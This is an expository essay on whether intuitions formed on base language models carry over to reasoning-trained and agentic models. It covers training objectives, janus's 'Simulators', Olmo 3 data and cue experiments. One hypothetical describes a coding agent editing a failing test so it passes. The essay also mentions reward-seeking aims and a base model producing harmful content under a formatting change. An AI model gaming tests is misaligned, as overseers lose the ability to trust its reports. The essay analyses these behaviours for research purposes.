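# Whether intuitions from base models still apply to reasoning-trained language models

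## Base models, reasoning training and the simulator view

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model, which only estimates what comes next in a given text. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into the chat assistants and software agents that people use.

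AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Many of its researchers formed their picture of language models between about 2020 and 2022, when they worked mostly with base models. They came to see the network as a simulator, which produces text as its likely author would and can therefore write as a physicist or a villain without being either. The strongest models now also go through long reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems and finishing tasks. This is a reason to doubt the simulator view, because its main argument was based on how base models learn.

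### How a base model learns and writes

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the network processes a passage and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to lower a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. On average, the penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies, so a network that cannot predict which of two words will follow minimizes its average penalty by dividing the probability between them. Developers often pretrain on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training.

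The penalty in this procedure depends only on how well the network predicts what somebody wrote, regardless of whether the text is true or helpful. Every passage comes from the corpus, so the network's prediction at one position has no effect on the text at the next.

To generate text with a base model, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities for the next token, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program almost always picks the most likely token when the temperature is near zero, and follows the model's probabilities when it is one. Two runs from the same prompt diverge at the first token where the draws differ.

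A base model continues its prompt, and the continuation need not be an answer. Ivison (2026) gives examples in *Language Model Post-Training*, a set of slides for a University of Washington course. The bare prompt "What is 2+2?" produced a string of further exercises. The prompt "Q: What is 2+2? A:" produced "Four", then a joke about differentiation, then a passage in Chinese about catching up with light. A question about the capital of Australia produced a short dialogue in which a speaker claims not to know, admits to joking, names Canberra, and then hears the same question again. In an example from the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from late 2025, was given the prompt "List three causes of World War I." and produced a homework-help web page, complete with user names and timestamps. These outputs are normal for a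 base model, because the web is full of exercise sheets and homework sites, and a one-line prompt does little to rule them out.

### The later stages

Post-training usually starts with imitation. Developers collect conversations that contain good replies and go on training with the same next-token penalty, now on those replies. This was the first of three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The other two steps brought in human preferences. People compared replies to the same prompt and marked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each reply a score r. In the usual version, the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person would prefer one reply to the other. Reinforcement learning came last: the language model wrote replies, the reward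 model scored them, and an algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely. The standard name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before this step. KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

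The formula also helps explain why people who thought of models as simulators kept that view when RLHF arrived. Its exact optimum is π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the earlier model's distribution over replies, π₀, reweighted by reward. A reply that had zero probability under the earlier model therefore stays at zero, however high its reward. The new model stays close to the old one when β is large, but the reward can outweigh the old model's probabilities when β is small.

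Reasoning training replaces the learned score with an automatic check. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of summing all primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the model's text and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. Training samples several answers to each question, adjusts the parameters to make the ones that passed more likely, and repeats, sometimes going over the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. In this basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the wording of the reasoning is not directly rewarded. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use the method successfully. For Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, and performance was still rising when the team had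 to stop, according to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

Agent training, which Lambert lists as the new phase of 2026, extends this over many steps. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit. A program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task ends and the model receives a reward. As in reasoning training, the model reads its own earlier tokens, but its output also changes things outside the text, and it reads the results of those changes.

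In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and moved on to John McCain, as if filling in a list of office-holders. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base, replied with a full sentence naming Bush and then gave the dates of his two terms. A reasoning model would typically first write a line or two of working, for instance that 2006 falls in Bush's second term, and then give much the same answer as Tülu.

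The reasoning is easier to see in a less trivial request. Lambert compares the responses of DeepSeek's chat model V3 and R1 to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. V3 outputs only the poem, while R1 starts with "Okay, the user wants a short poem about a goldfish" and goes through images, themes and a possible rhyme scheme before writing the poem.

### The essay "Simulators"

The pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators" in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, after hundreds of hours of work with GPT-3. The essay criticized the vocabulary of older alignment theory, which sorted possible AIs into agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions truthfully, genies that carry out commands, and tools. Depending on the prompt, GPT-3 could behave like any of these or like its opposite. It was a particularly poor oracle, because a network trained to match its corpus must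 predict people's mistakes as accurately as their knowledge.

Instead of using these categories, janus compared language models to physics. The trained network is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token based on the text so far. Applying the rule repeatedly extends the text, much as physical law carries planets forward from their starting positions. The essay calls the network the simulator, and calls the things it produces in the text, such as a narrator or a chatbot, simulacra. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, has the same structure. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, but it would be a mistake to say that the rule travels. It would be the same mistake to blame the simulator for a simulated character's failure.

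The simulator view attributes goals to the characters a base model writes, rather than to the network itself. One reason is that a single network can write both the hero and the enemy in a scene, and it drops both when the scene ends. Another is that a character's goals come largely from the prompt, which the network does not choose. The strongest argument is about training. Pretraining scores each prediction directly against a token that is already fixed. It does not sample outputs or act on them, so it has no opportunity to favour predictions for their consequences.

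janus set this against a rival description, on which GPT is an actor whose one desire is to predict well. Such an actor ought to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, try to improve itself, and resist being switched off. janus had seen no evidence for such an actor and thought that nothing in the training would create one. The essay's general claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims at all, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own.

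The argument from training is a good one, but it covers only pure prediction. janus acknowledges this in the essay, which assumes a network that really did learn to predict and leaves open what reinforcement learning does to a simulator. In reasoning and agent training, the model produces whole outputs and the reward depends on how they turn out, so the argument's premise no longer holds. The conclusion may still be true of such models, but it would need other support.

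Many readers thought the simulator view would still apply after further training. Scott Alexander, summarizing the view on the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that human feedback had left ChatGPT a simulator and only confined it to one character, a helpful, harmless and honest Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops that idea in more detail, proposing that post-training selects and refines one character learned in pretraining.

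Critics of the essay objected instead that much of the work of predicting text is nothing like simulating its writer. Suppose a web page shows a hash (a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse) and then the text it came from. The person who made the page had the text first. A predictor sees the hash first, so it would have to reverse the hash to predict the text, and simulating that person wouldn't help. Base models also know more than any single author does. Some readers took the essay to imply that language models could never beat people at a task, which has proved false. Defenders answered, fairly, that the essay describes how texts unfold and makes almost no claim about what goes on inside the network. On their reading, it offers a rule of thumb for base models, which is to work out what process most likely produced the text so far and expect whatever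 that process would produce next.

### Five intuitions

The simulator view combines at least five claims that depend on different facts about training, so one can be false even if another is true. People nonetheless tend to accept or reject the view as a whole.

1. The prompt is evidence about what kind of text this is. A base model has no separate channel for instructions. Layout, tone and spelling mistakes all bear on which documents could have begun this way.
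2. Training examples are evidence about what kind of character is speaking. If further training shows a speaker doing something, the model should become more likely to write as the sort of person who does such things, including in situations that the examples never touched.
3. Written reasoning reads as human-like text. A base model's step-by-step working derives from people's worked solutions, so a reader can follow it in roughly the way one follows a person's notes.
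4. Any output is one draw from many possible ones. The object to study is the whole distribution of continuations, and a single transcript is a sample of size one.
5. Aims belong to a character, not to the network. A villain's plan in the output reveals something about the scene and very little about any lasting purpose in the system that wrote it.

### The skills that grew with the view

These ideas came out of practice and led to working habits, such as writing a prompt as the opening of a document. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, advise looking for a prompt that a human writer would continue in the desired way. They tried this on French-to-English translation with two versions of GPT-3, scoring the output by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

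On the larger model, Reynolds and McDonell's rerun of OpenAI's own prompt format scored 18.7 with no solved examples and 27.9 with ten. A bare layout, with "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it, scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example to the bare layout lowered the score to 27.6, and the output showed that the model had continued the example and the new sentence as parts of one story. With ten examples the score recovered to 33.4. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples in a prompt often serve to show which task is meant, and teach the model little that it could not already do. The evidence is thin because it covers only one task and two models, and on the smaller model the bare layout (23.5) scored below OpenAI's format with ten examples (25.1). Still, on the larger model, a change of layout that added no information about French raised the score more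 than ten worked translations did, as one would expect if the prompt acts as evidence about the document.

A tip in the same paper illustrates this way of thinking. For patient explanations and frank corrections, the paper suggests setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student instead of listing those demands. A list might equally well open a comic dialogue in which the other party corrects everything and grows more and more exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student already implies the wanted behaviour, which makes the comic version less likely.

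Exploring branches is another of these skills. *Multiversal views on language models*, a companion paper by Reynolds and McDonell (2021), treats a language model as a generator of many possible continuations, each a single path through a branching tree. Loom, the tool janus developed for working this way, displays the tree. The version published as socketteer's *loom* lets a user generate any number of continuations from a point in the text, follow one, edit it, and go back to branch off elsewhere. The user can also step through the alternative tokens at a given position and swap one in, which shows how much of a passage depended on one sampled token.

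Another useful habit is reading many samples from the same prompt. Reynolds and McDonell point out that the model's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue a prompt, so an ambiguous prompt gives continuations that contradict one another, as if different people had written them. Reading twenty samples instead of one will show which interpretations of the prompt the continuations follow. The habit also guards against deciding too early that a model cannot do something. Astral Codex Ten retells a story from janus's essay about a user who got a foolish answer from GPT, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer.

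### What it means for an intuition to transfer

An intuition transfers to reasoning and agentic models if it still predicts their behaviour better than a simpler rival does. The comparison is needed because the word "simulator" can be stretched to fit nearly any system that works step by step. Critics of janus's essay raised the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, which also plays out a game move by move. The reply was that AlphaZero, if given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, would not go on playing like Carlsen. A base model does continue in the manner of its prompt, so the simulator view is falsifiable for base models, and it should be falsifiable for their successors too.

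| Intuition | A simpler rival for reasoning and agentic models |
|---|---|
| The prompt is evidence about the kind of text | The model carries out the instruction, whatever document the prompt resembles |
| Training examples are evidence about the character | Training strengthens the rewarded behaviour and its close relatives, and little else |
| Written reasoning reads as human-like text | The reasoning is whatever string of tokens led to reward, and its plain meaning may mislead |
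| Any output is one draw from many | Training has made one answer so likely that a single sample is nearly enough |
| Aims belong to a character | The network itself has acquired aims from what training rewarded, with reward-seeking (acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards) as one form |

If an intuition and its rival lead to the same prediction, the rival is preferable because it is simpler. The result can also differ between kinds of behaviour, so each row may not have a single yes-or-no answer.

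Explanations found after the fact should count for less. Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test and edits the test instead of the program. A believer in the simulator view can say the model was writing as a programmer who cuts corners, but could equally have cited a conscientious programmer if the model had repaired the program. A rival explanation is that training rewarded passing tests, so the model does what makes tests pass. Suppose that, before the result was known, the simulator view would have implied a probability of 0.5 for each outcome, and the rival a probability of 0.8 for the edit. Then the edit favours the rival by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, however well the corner-cutting character fits the behaviour. To gain support for the character explanation, its defender has to state beforehand which character the training will bring out and what that character will do in a different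 setting, where the rival explanation predicts no change.

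## How present-day base models differ from the early ones

GPT-3 came out in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so its training text contained no ChatGPT conversations. People who studied its behaviour were studying a model of a web that people had written. The training text of a base model from 2025 or 2026 also includes web pages that quote and discuss AI assistants, and developers add text that AI models wrote for training, including quiz questions, sample conversations and long worked reasoning.

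### What is now in the training text

Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, is unusually well documented because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data along with the models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training. The first uses about 5.9 trillion tokens. The second, called mid-training, uses 100 billion tokens of selected text, much of it similar to the tasks the finished model will be given. The third teaches the model to handle long documents.

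The first stage's data looks traditional, with web pages supplying 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%. The web crawl runs to the end of 2024, so it covers two years in which people were posting chatbot output. The team excluded question-and-answer and chat data from this stage, but chat still influenced it through the classifier they trained to rank web pages by quality. The classifier's examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, one of them logs of real ChatGPT use. High-scoring pages could be repeated up to seven times in the mix, which favours pages that resemble a chatbot's replies.

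The mid-training mix differs much more from an ordinary web corpus:

| Kind of text in Olmo 3's mid-training | Approximate share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and academic PDFs | 32% |
| Code, half of it synthetic | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 14% |
| Worked reasoning | 8% |
| Instructions with responses | 6% |

More than half of this mix is synthetic. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and a Qwen chat model wrote comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Much of the worked reasoning came from reasoning-trained models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ. One set of tasks was designed to exercise backtracking and self-evaluation, and another contained only reasoning whose final answer a program had confirmed. Olmo 3 Base therefore learned to predict the output of reasoning models before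 any reinforcement learning.

Developers have a clear incentive to include reasoning and instruction data in mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues compared two mid-training runs of equal length, with and without that data. The run with it scored higher on all six groups of base-model tests, including mathematics, where it scored 48.7 compared with 43.1 for the other run.

They also tried keeping the special tokens that chat software uses to mark each turn of a conversation. The base model produced those tokens in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 49% to zero, mostly because the grading program could no longer parse the answers. The team replaced the tokens with blank lines, so a conversation with an assistant can look like ordinary paragraphs in this corpus.

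### Two tokens that make a base model reason

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that much of a base model's measured ability depends on how its response begins. They supplied the first two tokens and let the model write the rest, without changing its parameters. The first token for Olmo-3-7B was a full stop with a blank line, and the second was "Okay". For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the tokens were "Alright" and a comma. The comparison models were trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning, with no imitation stage in between. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct.

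| Benchmark | Olmo, no cue | Olmo, cue | Olmo, after RL | Qwen, no cue | Qwen, cue | Qwen, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 2023 (school contest) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
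| HumanEval (short programs) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

The cue matches reinforcement learning on most of these tests, but it closes only about half of Olmo's gap on AIME and makes Qwen slightly worse at programming.

Wang and colleagues searched for a cue without using an answer key. For each model, they took the 20 openings it was most likely to write, sampled 16 responses from each opening to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often. Ten random openings on Olmo scored between 27% and 47% on MATH-500, so an unusual opening alone does not explain the cue's gain. Length does not explain it either, because some openings led to responses about twice as long as the cue's but scored lower than the model did without a cue.

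Olmo's uncued score is an average over several kinds of document. Without a cue, the model begins a new paragraph in 29% of its responses. These nearly always continue with "Okay" and are right 72% of the time. Responses that start only a new line are more common. They often continue with "Answer" or "Problem" and are right 25% of the time. When "Answer" is supplied as the opening, the typical response is five tokens long. When "Problem" is supplied, responses are right 6% of the time. One of them restated the question under a heading, gave a "fine-grained rationale", and listed the steps but never carried them out.

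Reinforcement learning mostly changed which opening the model produced. Over 300 training steps, the probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the models' predictions before and after training differed most at the first two tokens and little after that. Wang and colleagues had each version of Olmo continue the other's openings. The base model scored 78% on MATH-500 when continuing the trained model's openings, while the trained model scored 44% when continuing the base model's, hardly better than the base model alone.

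### Tracing the cue to the data

In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the worked reasoning opens with "Okay". To test whether this association gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues took the model from before mid-training and ran a shortened mid-training on 10 billion tokens of altered text. They first replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. Responses that opened with "Chicken" then scored 37% on MATH-500. Without the edit, they scored 2%, and the word led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. The edited model still used "chicken" for a bird or a food in other contexts. When they repeated the edit over the full 100 billion tokens, the score for responses opening with "Chicken" rose to 77%.

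A second edit also replaced "Question:" with "Okay," before short quiz questions. The score with the "Okay" cue then dropped to 0.2%, because the model tended to write a new quiz question instead of solving the one it was given. Instructions in the prompt can acquire an effect in the same way. After an edit changed "step by step" to "duck duck goose", the score with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, about the same as with "Think step by step".

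Frequency in the mid-training data explains only part of the effect. "Okay" still worked after the first edit had removed it from that data, and "Hmm", which opens only 13 of nearly 149,000 reasoning texts, worked almost as well as "Okay" in the unedited run. The "Okay" cue already helped before mid-training began, and its advantage grew during mid-training. Perhaps the model had already learned from web text to associate such words with people thinking aloud, and mid-training strengthened the association. Either way, the results fit the first of the five intuitions, that a base model treats the text so far as evidence about what kind of document it is in. They also show that an arbitrary word such as "chicken" can serve as this evidence if the right documents begin with it.

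The cue's position also matters, as one would expect on that account. Accuracy was 38% with no cue. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response raised it to about 70%, while inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth lowered it to between 23% and 30%, presumably because the earlier paragraphs had already established what kind of text it was.

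### Refusals from a base model

The opening also affects how a base model responds to dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues tested the Olmo-3-7B base model on 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones worded to resemble them. With the opening "I'm sorry", the model refused both kinds, including a harmless question about how to stop a Python process. With the reasoning cue, it refused more selectively, much as the post-trained Olmo models do, and gave harmful content in 0.2% of its responses to unsafe requests. When "Okay," was on the same line, without a full stop or blank line before it, the rate was 42.4%.

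In one example, the reasoning cue led to a passage that discussed the request and described it as a serious crime, while "Okay," led straight into instructions. Both openings moved the model's internal activity closer to its activity on worked reasoning, so this similarity did not predict which response would be safe. Olmo's training text, in both the first stage and mid-training, also includes documents with refusal-style paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Whether this base model refuses harmful requests depends on the presence of a blank line.

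### Self-correction during pretraining

DeepSeek's report on R1 described reflection, in which a model reconsiders its own reasoning, as emerging from reinforcement learning. Researchers at Essential AI looked for it during pretraining in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They tested 40 partly pretrained checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Each prompt contained reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". This reasoning was either the model's own failed attempt or text from another source with errors planted in it.

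One 32-billion-parameter checkpoint had to find an input that makes a short program produce a given output. It first answered with the output itself. After "Wait,", it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and found a correct input. Of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, 231 included at least one recovery from a planted error, and 154 included at least one recovery from the model's own error. Accuracy also rose with more pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining computation averaged 0.76.

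However, one success per combination is a low bar, and the study counts every correct answer as reflection, even when the text never mentions a mistake. A stronger model might ignore the bad reasoning and solve the problem from scratch. The word "Wait," also prompts some of the self-correction. Without such prompting, a pretrained model reflected on its reasoning in only about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500, according to *From Emergence to Control* (2025). So pretraining can give a model the ability to self-correct without making the model likely to use it.

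By contrast, about half of Olmo-3-7B's uncued responses to the same benchmark contain a phrase such as "let me check" or "verify", and 97% do after the reasoning cue. The comparison is rough because the studies define reflection differently, but the worked reasoning in mid-training is an obvious possible cause of the difference.

### Which old habits still work

The gap between base and reasoning models has narrowed, though less than the cue results suggest. The comparison models in that study had received only reinforcement learning, but Olmo-3-7B-Think, which went through full post-training, scored 96.5% on MATH-500, compared with 78% for the cued base model. The study also found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from 2024. Its editing experiments covered only Olmo and SmolLM3, both trained on data that included worked reasoning.

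Some prompting habits learned on GPT-3 fail on present-day base models such as Olmo-3-7B. Adding worked examples to the prompt used to be a standard remedy for poor answers. It still helps Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 0.5% to 19% with four examples. Olmo-3-7B scored 39% with four examples, 42% with a plain instruction, and 68% when its cue was added after the examples. Someone used to GPT-3 might reasonably have tried more examples and so underrated the model.

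The kind of human document a prompt resembles has also become a less reliable guide to how a base model will continue it. Wang and colleagues took Olmo after the shortened mid-training on unaltered text and gave it the sentence "The recipe is simple." and a new paragraph starting with "Okay". Where a cook might have gone on to the ingredients, the model wrote "let's see. The user wants to make a simple recipe", although the prompt contained no user. The most likely author of the passage was now an AI assistant. The rule of thumb about likely sources still predicts this continuation, but only for someone who knows that the corpus contains text written by such assistants.

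Recent base models are still trained to predict text, though they may no longer be clean examples of pure text prediction. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue that a base model is trained to produce plausible text and is correct only incidentally, however good its corpus. Good textbooks contain wrong answers for teaching purposes, so a model might properly continue "Answer:" with a wrong option and an explanation of the error. They conclude that findings about reasoning in base models may not hold for post-trained ones. Olmo's "Problem" responses, which include steps that nobody carries out, support their argument. But mid-training weakens the contrast between plausible and correct text. Some of the reasoning in Olmo's corpus was included only after passing a correctness check, so the plausible continuation after "Okay" is more often the correct one.

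The objection weakens arguments about where a behaviour came from more seriously. A base model that checks its work before any reinforcement learning of its own may not have learned the habit from human writing. In Olmo 3's case, the habit could have arisen during the reinforcement learning of o4-mini or QwQ and reached Olmo by imitation. The cue study therefore shows that Olmo did not need its own reinforcement learning to acquire its style of reasoning, but it does not settle whether reinforcement learning first produced that style in another model.

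Open models partly solve this problem because their developers release checkpoints from each stage of training. Wang and colleagues used these to test the "Okay" cue before mid-training. But even a checkpoint from the end of Olmo's first stage had trained on web text from the ChatGPT years, so its situation is closer to GPT-3's but not the same. Open models also have an advantage over GPT-3 for research, because a researcher can change a word in the training text, repeat a stage of training and see what the model does differently. OpenAI never released the data needed to do this with GPT-3.

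## What reasoning training changes and what it reuses

Reasoning training starts from a model that already solves some problems some of the time. Researchers disagree about whether the training mostly makes the model's existing solutions more frequent or also builds procedures that the earlier model lacked. If only the frequencies change, someone who has read thousands of base-model samples has already seen most of what a reasoning model can write, and mainly has to learn the new frequencies. If training also builds new procedures, that experience is a poorer guide.

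### One training step

Most open research uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced with a mathematics model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical version. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is a common name for reasoning training.) The model writes eight answers to one problem, and each answer receives a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

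Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update, and it often adds a small penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, usually the starting model.

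Every token in an answer has the same advantage, because the reward depends only on the final result. Training therefore reinforces pointless detours and lucky guesses in correct answers, along with the steps that solved the problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes an extreme case, in which a model was trained on a single geometry problem that it could get right by writing only a number. After 58 training steps on that problem, the model's average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score had fallen from 65% to 48%.

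When all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This is common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 85% of groups. The same study sorted training problems by how the starting model did in eight tries, and trained on each set separately. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on problems it had solved in some of its eight tries, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 36.1 to 47.6. When it trained on problems it had failed every time, its score fell slightly, from 36.1 to 35.5.

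### The ideal result, with a worked example

Suppose reasoning training has the same KL penalty as training on human feedback. Its ideal result then has the same form too:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β)

π₀ is the starting model, π* is the ideally trained one, and y is a complete answer, including its written reasoning, to the problem x. As before, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one.

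With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of every wrong answer unchanged. Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers to a problem are correct. Its pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, is 2%. Its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct, is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If β is 0.233, exp(1/β) is about 73, so the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by about 73. They rise from 0.02/0.98, about 0.0204, to about 1.49, or a pass@1 of 60%.

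A user who sees one answer at a time would notice a large improvement, yet the model has learned no new solution. The proportions among its correct answers also stay the same, so if 95% used algebra and 5% used a geometric shortcut before training, the same is true afterwards. For answers much rarer than 2%, training at this strength raises the chance of success roughly as much as giving the starting model 73 tries and using an answer key to pick out a correct one. A solution that the starting model finds once in a million tries would then appear about 7 times in 100,000, which is still practically out of reach.

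Real training can go further than this example because the penalty is often much weaker. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses a β of 0.001, which makes exp(1/β) so large that the ideal model would almost always be correct on any problem with a possible correct answer. Sampling then becomes the main limit, since an algorithm can't reinforce an answer it never samples. Developers can also replace the reference model with the current one partway through training, so that the penalty is measured from the new model. At the β of the example, three such rounds would raise a solution's probability from one in a million to about 28%.

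The formula also treats each problem separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on problems the model can sometimes solve may make certain steps more reliable, and those steps may also occur in solutions to problems it previously could not solve. The model may then start to solve some of these harder problems, and training can reinforce those successes. Long training could build up an ability this way, even though each update only reweights answers the current model has just written.

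### Sampling the starting model many times

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reasoning training reuses abilities the base model already has, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared the pass@k of base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with that of reasoning-trained versions. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

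Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its tries at each. For 24 of these, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guesses almost never pass all the tests.

Under the formula for ideal training, the odds of a correct answer rise on every problem that has one, so pass@k should rise for every k. The formula therefore does not predict that base models will overtake reasoning-trained ones, and the loss must come from the ways real training departs from the ideal. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) cites two explanations from later work. Small groups of samples miss rare successes on hard problems, and training tends to reinforce solutions that were already likely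 at the expense of others.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a more direct test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token and that the trained model got right. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. But these problems were not hard for the base model. On average, 23.5% of its samples were correct, so a success within 64 tries was close to certain for most of the problems, which makes the result weaker than it sounds.

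Yang's own study covers more ground. It compares 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models from which their reinforcement learning started, on physics and competition mathematics. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, which is the effect of reaching an answer before the token limit;
- reliability, which is the effect of being correct more often once finished;
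- reach, which is the score on problems that the starting model finished in all eight tries and got wrong every time, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

At each model's own training limit, the average gain on physics consisted of 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach contributed at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets. Yang also examined 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. With 56 more samples each, the starting models solved 87 of them. The difference disappeared on another 22 when Yang regenerated the answers, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer. On the remaining three, the trained model appeared to have some physics knowledge that the starting model lacked.

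In comparisons of starting and trained models, a tight token limit can make shorter writing look like better reasoning. On problems where a trained model did better under a limit of 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

However, all 20 starting models could already write long reasoning, and many had learned it by imitating stronger reasoning models. Yang's result therefore shows that a further round of reinforcement learning added few new solutions. As with Olmo 3, some of the existing solutions may have come from another model's reinforcement learning. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), for example, the word "wait" remained absent from Qwen2.5-7B's output on all five benchmarks after reinforcement learning. MiMo-7B's base model had already learned the word from pretraining data that included worked reasoning,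 and reinforcement learning raised its rate from 4.95 to 6.62 per thousand tokens.

There is less evidence on agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) examines the queries that models write when searching for information. After reinforcement learning, 84% of the model's query sequences had no match among the starting model's attempts at the same problem, compared with 98% after training by imitation. The paper interprets this and two related measurements as signs of reweighting. That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't require it, because 84% is a large share and an exact-match count cannot distinguish a new search strategy from new wording.

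### Sharpening without training

If reasoning training only sharpens a model's distribution, sharpening the distribution directly, without rewards, should give the same gain. In 2025, Aayush Karan and Yilun Du proposed doing this with a method they call power sampling, which draws whole answers from the base model in proportion to p^α, where p is an answer's original probability. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method came close to GRPO on MATH-500, according to a summary in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who then tried it on harder problems.

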